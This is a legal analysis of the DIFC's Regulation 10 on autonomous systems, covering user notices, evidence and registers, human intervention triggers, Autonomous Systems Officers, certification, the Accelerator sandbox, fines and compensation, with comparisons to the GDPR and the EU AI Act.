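DIFC courts do not have to follow the Court of Justice of the EU. They could fairly easily adopt that court's view that a score can be a decision, because GDPR Article 22 and Article 38 of the DIFC Data Protection Law describe decisions in similar terms. The court's reading of Article 22 as a prohibition would not fit Article 38, which gives only a right to object.

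### Complaints about a System's outcome

DIFC's Regulation 10.3.5 also lets people complain about the outcome of a System's processing, whether or not the outcome was solely automated and however minor its effects. For example, if a recruiter reads a System's ranking of forty candidates and genuinely exercises judgement before interviewing the top five, Articles 22 and 38 probably don't apply, but the candidate in sixth place can still complain about her rank.

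However, the complaint goes to the Commissioner, and Regulation 10.3.5 does not oblige the firm to reconsider anything. The Commissioner's main powers, such as issuing directions and imposing fines, apply to breaches of the law. A complaint that the ranking favoured men fits those powers well, because Regulation 10 requires Systems to be designed to treat people fairly. A complaint that the ranking was merely a poor judgement is less likely to succeed, unless it resulted from inaccurate data, which the statute also forbids.

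According to DLA Piper's *Updates to the DIFC Protection Laws* (2025), individuals can also sue controllers and processors that contravene the statute, under a right added by the July 2025 amendments and modelled on the GDPR's.

### The Regulation 10 notice

Regulation 10.2.2 applies when people use an app or website that employs a System to process personal data. Either the Deployer or the Operator must give the notice when someone first uses or accesses the System, so a bank and its technology supplier should agree in their contract which of them will do so.

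The notice must first alert users to any technology that may process personal data without human initiation, control or direction. For example, it should make clear whether the System is restricted to purposes that humans have defined or can set further purposes itself. It must then give a "comprehensive, true and plain" description of:

- the purposes that humans have defined, such as verifying identity and assessing credit;
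- the human-defined principles and limits within which the System can set further purposes;
- the System's output and how the firm uses it, for instance a score below which the app refuses a loan;
- the principles behind the System's development and operation, including built-in safeguards for compliance;
- the codes, certifications or principles it follows, which may come from bodies such as the OECD, UNESCO or the US standards agency NIST.

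It is hard to write a notice about a machine-learning model that is both "comprehensive" and "plain". A short notice with a link to more detail seems the sensible solution, and the statute allows links in ordinary privacy notices.

The notice is for "users", who are not always the people affected. If a bank's staff use a System to sort paper loan applications, the applicants never use or access it. They would have to rely on the ordinary privacy notices under Articles 29 and 30 of the statute, which must disclose any automated decision-making and give meaningful information about its logic and possible outcomes.

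The notice must also explain how the System affects people's rights and refer to Article 29(1)(h)(ix) of the statute. That provision applies when a firm intends to process data in a way that will restrict people's rights to have it corrected or erased, or to object to its use. The firm must explain the expected impact clearly and satisfy itself that the person understands and acknowledges it, for which a pre-ticked box would surely not be enough.

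This warning can make a firm's refusal lawful. Under Article 33(4), a firm that cannot correct or erase data for technical reasons does not break the law if it collected the data from the person and warned them in its notice. The notice must also have been explicit, clear and prominent, and must have expressly stated that correction or erasure would not be feasible. Article 34(3) has a similar rule for objections to processing. Both provisions could help a bank whose chatbot was trained on customers' conversations. The GDPR has no equivalent exemption.

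The exemption does not cover erasure when the processing was unlawful or relied on consent that the person has since withdrawn. It also does not cover data bought from a credit agency, because the firm did not collect that data from the person. It does not extend to Article 38, so a firm cannot use a notice to remove the right to manual review.

The 2026 proposals would make modest changes to the notice. According to Hadef & Partners, firms could cite "policy frameworks" as well as codes and certifications. If no relevant standard exists yet for a type of System, the notice would have to describe the firm's privacy-by-design measures instead, and the Commissioner could request an impact assessment or convene a review and audit body. New guidance would also require devices to provide the notice through a common means of interaction, such as a voice assistant, so a robot with no screen could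 presumably read its notice aloud.

### What firms must produce on request

The rest of Regulation 10.2.2 concerns evidence. An "affected party" can ask for:

- evidence that the System meets any audit or certification requirements;
- evidence of any algorithm that makes the System seek human intervention when its processing may have an unfair or discriminatory impact, with an assessment of the risk of unjust bias or high-risk processing.

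A "relevant party" can also ask for evidence of algorithms that make the System seek human intervention when public authorities, such as the police, must have access to personal data in connection with a crime, or when processing may breach Regulation 9. According to DataGuidance, Regulation 9 covers default cookie settings, conditions for consent, and notices about systems that may impair people's rights. The firm must assess the risks in both cases.

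A relevant party can also ask for a register of the System's uses and why they are necessary and proportionate. The register must show how people can exercise their rights, which third parties and authorities process the data, where they are located, their lawful basis for processing, and what safeguards protect data exports. It must also record whether the firm will use the System "solely to make automated decisions". This wording is a poor match for Article 38. If a System refuses loans by itself but also drafts letters, the firm could truthfully answer no, because the System is not used solely for decisions, and still owe applicants a manual review.

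Regulation 10 defines neither "affected party" nor "relevant party". A rejected loan applicant is clearly an affected party. "Relevant party" seems broader and could include a business partner or a fund buying the loans, but the regulation gives no test. It also sets no deadline for answering requests, whereas firms have a month to respond under the statute's right of access.

Firms may redact or summarise the evidence and assessments, but only as far as necessary to protect their intellectual property or comply with legal restrictions. The Commissioner can demand the full version and order changes to the redactions. The firm therefore decides first what to withhold, whereas under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* a firm that claims secrecy must submit the material to a regulator or court. The permission to redact does not cover the notice or the register. It also protects only the Deployer's or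 Operator's own intellectual property, so a bank that licenses a model may struggle to justify withholding the vendor's secrets.

### Human oversight

It is unclear whether every System must be able to trigger human intervention. The rule on discrimination requires evidence of "any" such algorithm, so a firm that has none arguably has nothing to show. The rules on public authorities and on Regulation 9 refer to "an algorithm or algorithms", which implies that one must exist. All three rules appear in a list of actions that firms must take, so it is safer to assume that a System needs a trigger for each.

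Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Regulation 10.2.2 sets no such requirements for the person who responds when the System calls for human intervention.

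The DIFC approach also depends on the System detecting problems, and discrimination is difficult to detect. One refused loan rarely looks discriminatory, and the pattern may appear only after hundreds of decisions. A DIFC firm would therefore do better to monitor results across groups and have that monitoring trigger a human review. The AI Act's approach has the opposite weakness, because a person who oversees thousands of decisions may stop paying attention, so the two approaches would work well together.

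### Who learns what, and when

| Rule | Who receives the information | When | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 10 notice | Users of an app or website | At first use or access | The System |
| Regulation 10 evidence and register | Affected or relevant parties | On request, with no deadline | The System |
| DIFC statute, Articles 29 and 30 | People whose data the firm processes | At collection, or normally within a month if the data comes from elsewhere | Automated decision-making in general |
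| GDPR Articles 13 and 14 | The same | Much the same | The same, at least for decisions under Article 22 |
| GDPR Article 15 | The person who asks | Normally within a month | The individual decision, if Article 22 covers it |
| AI Act Article 26 | Workers, and people about whom a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions | Before workplace use for workers; no time set for others | The use of the system |
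| AI Act Article 50 | People who deal with chatbots or encounter deepfakes or emotion recognition | By the first interaction or exposure | The system or its content |
| AI Act Article 86 | People whom a decision based on a listed high-risk system adversely affects | On request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

*Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 and that the European Commission has published guidelines on it. Articles 14 and 26 will apply later, along with the rest of the high-risk chapter. Article 86 is in a different chapter and appears to have applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, so probably few people can use it yet.

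The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act will matter most where a human makes the final decision. Like GDPR Article 22, it requires a legal or similarly significant effect, but the decision need not be solely automated. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so a borrower refused by a fully automated system will mainly use the GDPR. If a loan officer refused the loan based on a high-risk system's score, the borrower can use Article 86.

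Regulation 10 has no equivalent right to an explanation of an individual decision. It requires Systems to process data in a way that is explainable to people, but its notice, register and evidence all describe the System rather than individual decisions. The best basis for an individual explanation in the DIFC is the right of access in Article 33 of the statute. That right covers up-to-date information on the matters in Articles 29 and 30, including the logic of automated decisions.

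A DIFC court could interpret the right of access in Article 33 as the EU court interpreted Article 15 of the GDPR, since the key words are almost the same. But the EU court also relied on a recital that mentions an explanation and on the right to contest a decision, and Article 38 contains neither. A borrower refused a loan in the DIFC would be wise to request access under Article 33 and a manual review under Article 38 at the same time, because the review does not depend on how a court interprets the right of access.

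## Responsible officers, certification and penalties

A firm that puts a System to commercial use for high-risk processing needs an Autonomous Systems Officer (ASO), even if it has only one such use. The DIFC statute requires a Data Protection Officer (DPO) only for DIFC's own public bodies, firms that do high-risk processing systematically or regularly, and firms that the Commissioner orders to appoint one. A fund that tries out a new AI tool once for background checks on investors could therefore need an ASO but no DPO. Only a DPO is required for an insurer whose staff assess medical claims by hand.

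Malik writes that Deployers and Operators must appoint an ASO, and The Riffle's *DIFC Data Protection Regulation 10*, a newsletter summary of a briefing by the advisory firm 10 Leaves, states that both must. DIFC's text, however, requires that "the Deployer or Operator" has appointed one, so a single officer seems to be enough for a bank and its supplier together. Read literally, the text could even allow one officer at the supplier to serve every bank that uses its System. A bank that relied on this reading would have nobody of its own with the standing to question how it uses the System.

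A European firm that fails to appoint a required data protection officer risks a fine, but the failure doesn't in itself make its processing unlawful. A DIFC firm without an Autonomous Systems Officer, by contrast, may not use an autonomous system commercially for high-risk processing. Regulation 10 has no grace period for a vacancy, so a firm should probably name a deputy.

### What the officer does

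Regulation 10 gives the ASO the same or substantially similar competencies, status, role and tasks as a DPO has under Articles 17 and 18 of the statute, rather than setting out a job description.

Article 17 deals mainly with the officer's independence. The officer must be able to act on their own authority, report directly to senior management, and have enough resources and unrestricted access to the firm's information. Article 18 requires the officer to monitor compliance, advise the firm and its staff, advise on impact assessments, and deal with the Commissioner. The monitoring covers foreign data protection laws that bind the firm, so the officer of a DIFC wealth manager with French clients must also monitor compliance with the GDPR.

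These tasks suit a privacy lawyer better than someone who must judge whether a credit model has become less accurate. DIFC left the details of the officer's role for later. Its entry in the Global Privacy Assembly's *B3. Dubai International Financial Centre* (2024) describes an advisory committee of outside experts, including other privacy regulators, that would help develop the officer's obligations and "job description". Waystone later reported a public survey on what people expected of the role.

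Article 19 of the statute requires firms that must have a DPO to file an annual assessment with the Commissioner. Regulation 10 does not extend this requirement to ASOs, so an ASO who is not also the DPO does not have to file one.

Regulation 10 does not forbid one person from serving as both DPO and ASO, and Article 17 lets a DPO take on other work that creates no conflict of interest. Malik accepts the combination, and The Riffle does so if the person's competencies fit both roles. A conflict seems unlikely because both officers monitor and advise, unless the ASO also runs the data science team. In X-FAB Dresden (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a DPO has a conflict if another role involves deciding the purposes and means of processing. A DIFC court might well take the same view.

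Finding someone with the right skills is the more serious obstacle, and the 2026 proposals would make it harder. According to Hadef & Partners, the ASO would need a DPO's competencies as well as regulatory, technical and organisational expertise in system governance and certification, so a firm's DPO may not qualify. Firms that do not need an ASO would still have to make someone internally responsible for complying with these duties. The statute already has a similar rule for firms without a DPO.

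### The European counterparts

The DIFC's DPO is modelled on Articles 37 to 39 of the GDPR. The GDPR requires a DPO for public authorities and for organisations whose core activities involve large-scale, regular and systematic monitoring of people or large-scale use of sensitive or criminal-record data. The DPO's tasks under the GDPR are similar to those in Article 18 of the DIFC statute. The GDPR protects the officer more explicitly, by barring the employer from giving instructions on how to do the job and from dismissing or penalising the officer for doing it.

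The EU AI Act does not provide for such an officer. Its nearest equivalent is the duty on deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act. Such a person works with one system and may have to override individual outputs at short notice. An ASO oversees the firm's use of the technology, and Articles 17 and 18 give the officer no power to switch a system off. A DIFC bank could therefore have an excellent ASO but nobody overseeing individual loan decisions.

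Providers of high-risk systems must also have a quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. Banks can meet most of this duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law, so they may not need a new structure.

### How a System gets its certificate

According to Waystone's *Regulatory Update Middle East, September 2024* (2024), the Commissioner published the *Accreditation and Certification Framework for Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* that September. Under Part 1, an organisation that wants to certify Systems applies to the Commissioner, who reviews it against a set of criteria and can make it an Accredited Certification Body.

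Part 2 governs how that body certifies an applicant's System for high-risk processing. The applicant can be a firm that uses or operates the System or provides it to others. The body examines the System against audit criteria and programme requirements, according to GCC LexAI's summary of the framework, which is machine-written and so a weak source for details. Waystone adds that the firm must have an internal governance framework for its AI and take other organisational and technical measures, so the examination covers the organisation as well as the model.

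Malik and The Riffle both stress that each certificate covers only one System. A bank with separate high-risk tools for lending, hiring and medical insurance needs three certificates. If a vendor has certified its product, a customer can reasonably argue that the System complies, but the argument is weaker if the customer retrains the model on its own data or uses it for a new purpose. Mayer Brown warns that misstatements about certification may prompt an investigation.

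### When high-risk use became possible

No firm could meet the conditions in Regulation 10.3.3 until the Commissioner set certification requirements. Mayer Brown's January 2026 article treats these requirements as still to come, but Waystone's newsletter is better evidence that they already exist, because it appeared the month after the certification framework was published and describes the framework's contents. Baker McKenzie's *United Arab Emirates*, an article on a separate Dubai scheme for AI providers, also dates the framework to 2024.

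Regulation 10.3.2 requires every commercial System to meet any applicable certification requirements that the Commissioner sets. Mayer Brown distinguishes these general requirements from the stricter ones for high-risk processing, and may be right to do so. The 2024 framework is aimed only at high-risk processing, so a firm with an ordinary chatbot probably still has no certification requirement to meet.

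No firm could satisfy 10.3.3 from September 2023 to September 2024. After that, a firm still needed an accredited body to examine its System. Waystone's undated guide, written before 2026, advises firms to prepare for certification "once accreditation bodies are established", which suggests that none existed when it was written. The Executive Brief's *DIFC starts 30-day AI data rules consultation, with new Regulation 11 underway* (2026) reports that by June 2026 DIFC's materials included a list of approved bodies, but it does not name any of them.

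There may therefore have been a second period in which the rules existed but nobody could issue a certificate. This would help explain why DIFC planned to start enforcement only in early 2026. Even without enforcement, a firm that ran an uncertified high-risk System in 2025 was in breach if 10.3.3 covered its processing.

### Can the certifier also supply the officer?

Malik names one accredited body, Middle East Privacy, and says it supplies outsourced ASOs. Malik's employer, Vanta, markets its software together with Middle East Privacy, so a buyer should check the accreditation against DIFC's list.

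If the claim is accurate, the two businesses could easily conflict. An ASO advises on a System's risks and helps prepare it for certification, so an employer that also certified the System would be judging its own work, and refusing certification would embarrass its own officer. Malik does not claim that Middle East Privacy does both for the same client.

According to GCC LexAI's summary, certification bodies must demonstrate independence and subject expertise, and have transparent complaints procedures. This closely resembles Article 43 of the GDPR, which also requires certifiers to show that their other tasks create no conflict of interest. Where a national accreditation body accredits them, it applies the international standard ISO/IEC 17065, which bars a certifier from offering consultancy to its clients. *Accreditation requirements for certification bodies* (2026), from Malta's data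 protection regulator, the IDPC, has a section on mechanisms for safeguarding impartiality. In the DIFC, a general duty of independence should also prevent certifiers from advising the firms they certify. A firm would be wise to use different companies for its officer and its certificate in any case, because a certificate from its own adviser would be weak evidence in a dispute.

### Testing before certification

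DIFC soft-launched the Regulation 10 Accelerator before enforcement began. Waystone describes it as a sandbox where firms that are developing, buying or already using a System can test the System against Regulation 10 and identify its risks. The tests cover law, technology, privacy and policy.

According to GCC LexAI's *DIFC Regulation 10 Accelerator Framework*, companies with no presence in the DIFC may also apply to the Accelerator. Applicants answer initial questions, supply a design document and demonstration materials, and sign a mutual non-disclosure agreement if asked. The Accelerator can work alone or add to an existing regulatory sandbox.

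DIFC Innovation Hub's *Reg 10 Accelerator Workshop* advertised the platform as "worry free" compliance testing, a marketing phrase that shouldn't be read as immunity from enforcement. The EU AI Act, by contrast, exempts a provider from its administrative fines for conduct in its sandboxes if the provider follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, though the provider remains liable for damage to others. The provider can also use the authority's exit report as evidence in a later conformity assessment. Waystone treats DIFC certification as a separate step from the Accelerator, so a firm should expect to go through the full examination afterwards.

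### Recognising outside schemes

A proposed power in Regulation 11 would let the Commissioner recognise other certification schemes. Hadef & Partners expect that a System with a robust certificate from elsewhere may then not need to go through a completely separate DIFC process. The idea fits DIFC's recent policy. The Executive Brief reports that in December 2025 DIFC joined the Global CBPR system, an international scheme that certifies companies' handling of personal data across borders.

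It is hard to find an outside certificate that covers what Regulation 10 requires. Many firms are likely to propose ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. But Malik points out that it certifies an organisation's management system as a whole, whereas Regulation 10 requires certification of each System. The Commissioner could sensibly accept it as proof of good governance and still require an audit of the individual model.

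The EU AI Act does require assessment of individual systems, through a procedure called conformity assessment. For most uses in Annex III, including credit scoring and recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment itself. It checks its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and, in most cases, registers the system in an EU database. If the system is substantially modified, it must be assessed again.

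Biometric systems are the exception. Their provider can assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised European standards, or common specifications that the Commission has adopted in their place. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated. A bank's supplier might need one for software that infers customers' emotions from their faces during video calls. Annex III does not cover ordinary face login, which only confirms that people are who they claim to be. Notified bodies may not do consultancy work that compromises their independence, and their certificates for Annex III systems last at most four years.

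A Paris vendor of credit-scoring software will normally have a declaration it signed itself rather than a third-party certificate that the DIFC could recognise. The vendor's technical file would still save an auditor in Dubai a good deal of work. Few vendors will have even the declaration before December 2027, when these requirements begin to apply.

GDPR certification under Articles 42 and 43 resembles the DIFC's procedure more closely, but it is voluntary, whereas in the DIFC a firm needs a certificate to begin high-risk use lawfully. Under the GDPR, the regulator or an accredited body certifies specific processing operations against approved criteria for up to three years. The certificate does not reduce the firm's responsibility, although an authority must take it into account when deciding on a fine.

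### Fines and compensation

Regulation 10 sets no fines and relies on those in the statute. The Commissioner can impose scheduled fines for particular breaches, or a general fine that reflects the seriousness of the breach and the risk of harm. Baker McKenzie's *Regulators, Enforcement Priorities and Penalties*, written before the July 2025 amendments, explains that general fines have no statutory maximum and are for exceptional cases. It adds that the Commissioner is likely to look more favourably on firms that have tried to comply.

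*Dubai's DIFC Tightens AI Data Rules as Regulation 10 Enters Full Enforcement* (Noqta, 2026) puts fines since July 2025 at roughly $25,000 to $50,000 per violation, with no stated cap for repeated or flagrant breaches. A firm should check these figures against the schedule to the amended statute before relying on them.

The European percentages below are of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum fine is normally the fixed amount or the percentage, whichever is higher, but the AI Act applies the lower one to small and medium-sized companies.

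| Law | Type of breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| DIFC statute | Particular breaches | About $25,000 to $50,000 (Noqta) |
| DIFC statute | Serious breaches, by general fine | No statutory maximum |
| GDPR | Duties on DPOs, impact assessments and certification | €10 million or 2% |
| GDPR | Data protection principles and people's rights, including Article 22 | €20 million or 4% |
| EU AI Act | Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% |
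| EU AI Act | Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% |
| EU AI Act | Misleading information to authorities or notified bodies | €7.5 million or 1% |

A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million for using emotion recognition on staff in breach of the AI Act, and up to €80 million for breaching GDPR Article 22. The DIFC's scheduled fines are tiny by comparison and might do little to deter a large bank. An order to stop using an uncertified lending model would cost the bank far more, so the Commissioner's power to issue directions is probably the stronger deterrent.

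Compensation claims could also become expensive. DIFC's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that people can apply to the DIFC Courts for compensation under Article 64. A controller involved in unlawful processing is liable for the damage, but a processor is liable only if it breached duties aimed at processors or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. Dubai Media Office's *DIFC announces consultation for amendments to select DIFC legislation* (2025) presented the private right of action, which followed in July 2025, as a way to strengthen individuals' remedies.

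Regulation 10's broad definition of a Deployer makes this liability unusually wide. A borrower could try to sue a fund that received a bank's credit scores, even if the fund never ran the System that caused the harm. The borrower would still have to show that the breach caused the damage, which is fairly easy if the model used someone else's debts by mistake but hard if the only breach is a missing certificate.

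Article 82 of the GDPR also gives people a right to compensation, but a controller is not liable if it proves it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. The AI Act creates no right to compensation. Someone harmed by a breach has to sue under the GDPR, a consumer or product liability law, or national law.

### Enforcement so far

DIFC's *Supervision & Enforcement* page, which has figures up to 2025, records no case under Regulation 10. It lists four decision notices after investigations since 2022: two in 2022, one in 2024 and one in 2025. Administrative fines are much more common, with 173 decision notices in 2023 and 64 in 2024, but DIFC attributes them to basic failures, such as not renewing a registration or not answering an investigator. The Commissioner's office also carried out 331 inspections in 2024, and could use such inspections to ask firms about certificates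 and ASOs.

Noqta and Malik both wrote months after enforcement began in January 2026, but neither mentions a fine, an order or an investigation. According to its FAQs, DIFC prefers to settle complaints, usually through an apology, a release of information or something similar, so some cases may never become public.

European regulators have already fined firms over automated decisions. In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 because it rejected credit card applications automatically and failed to properly explain the refusals to customers who asked.
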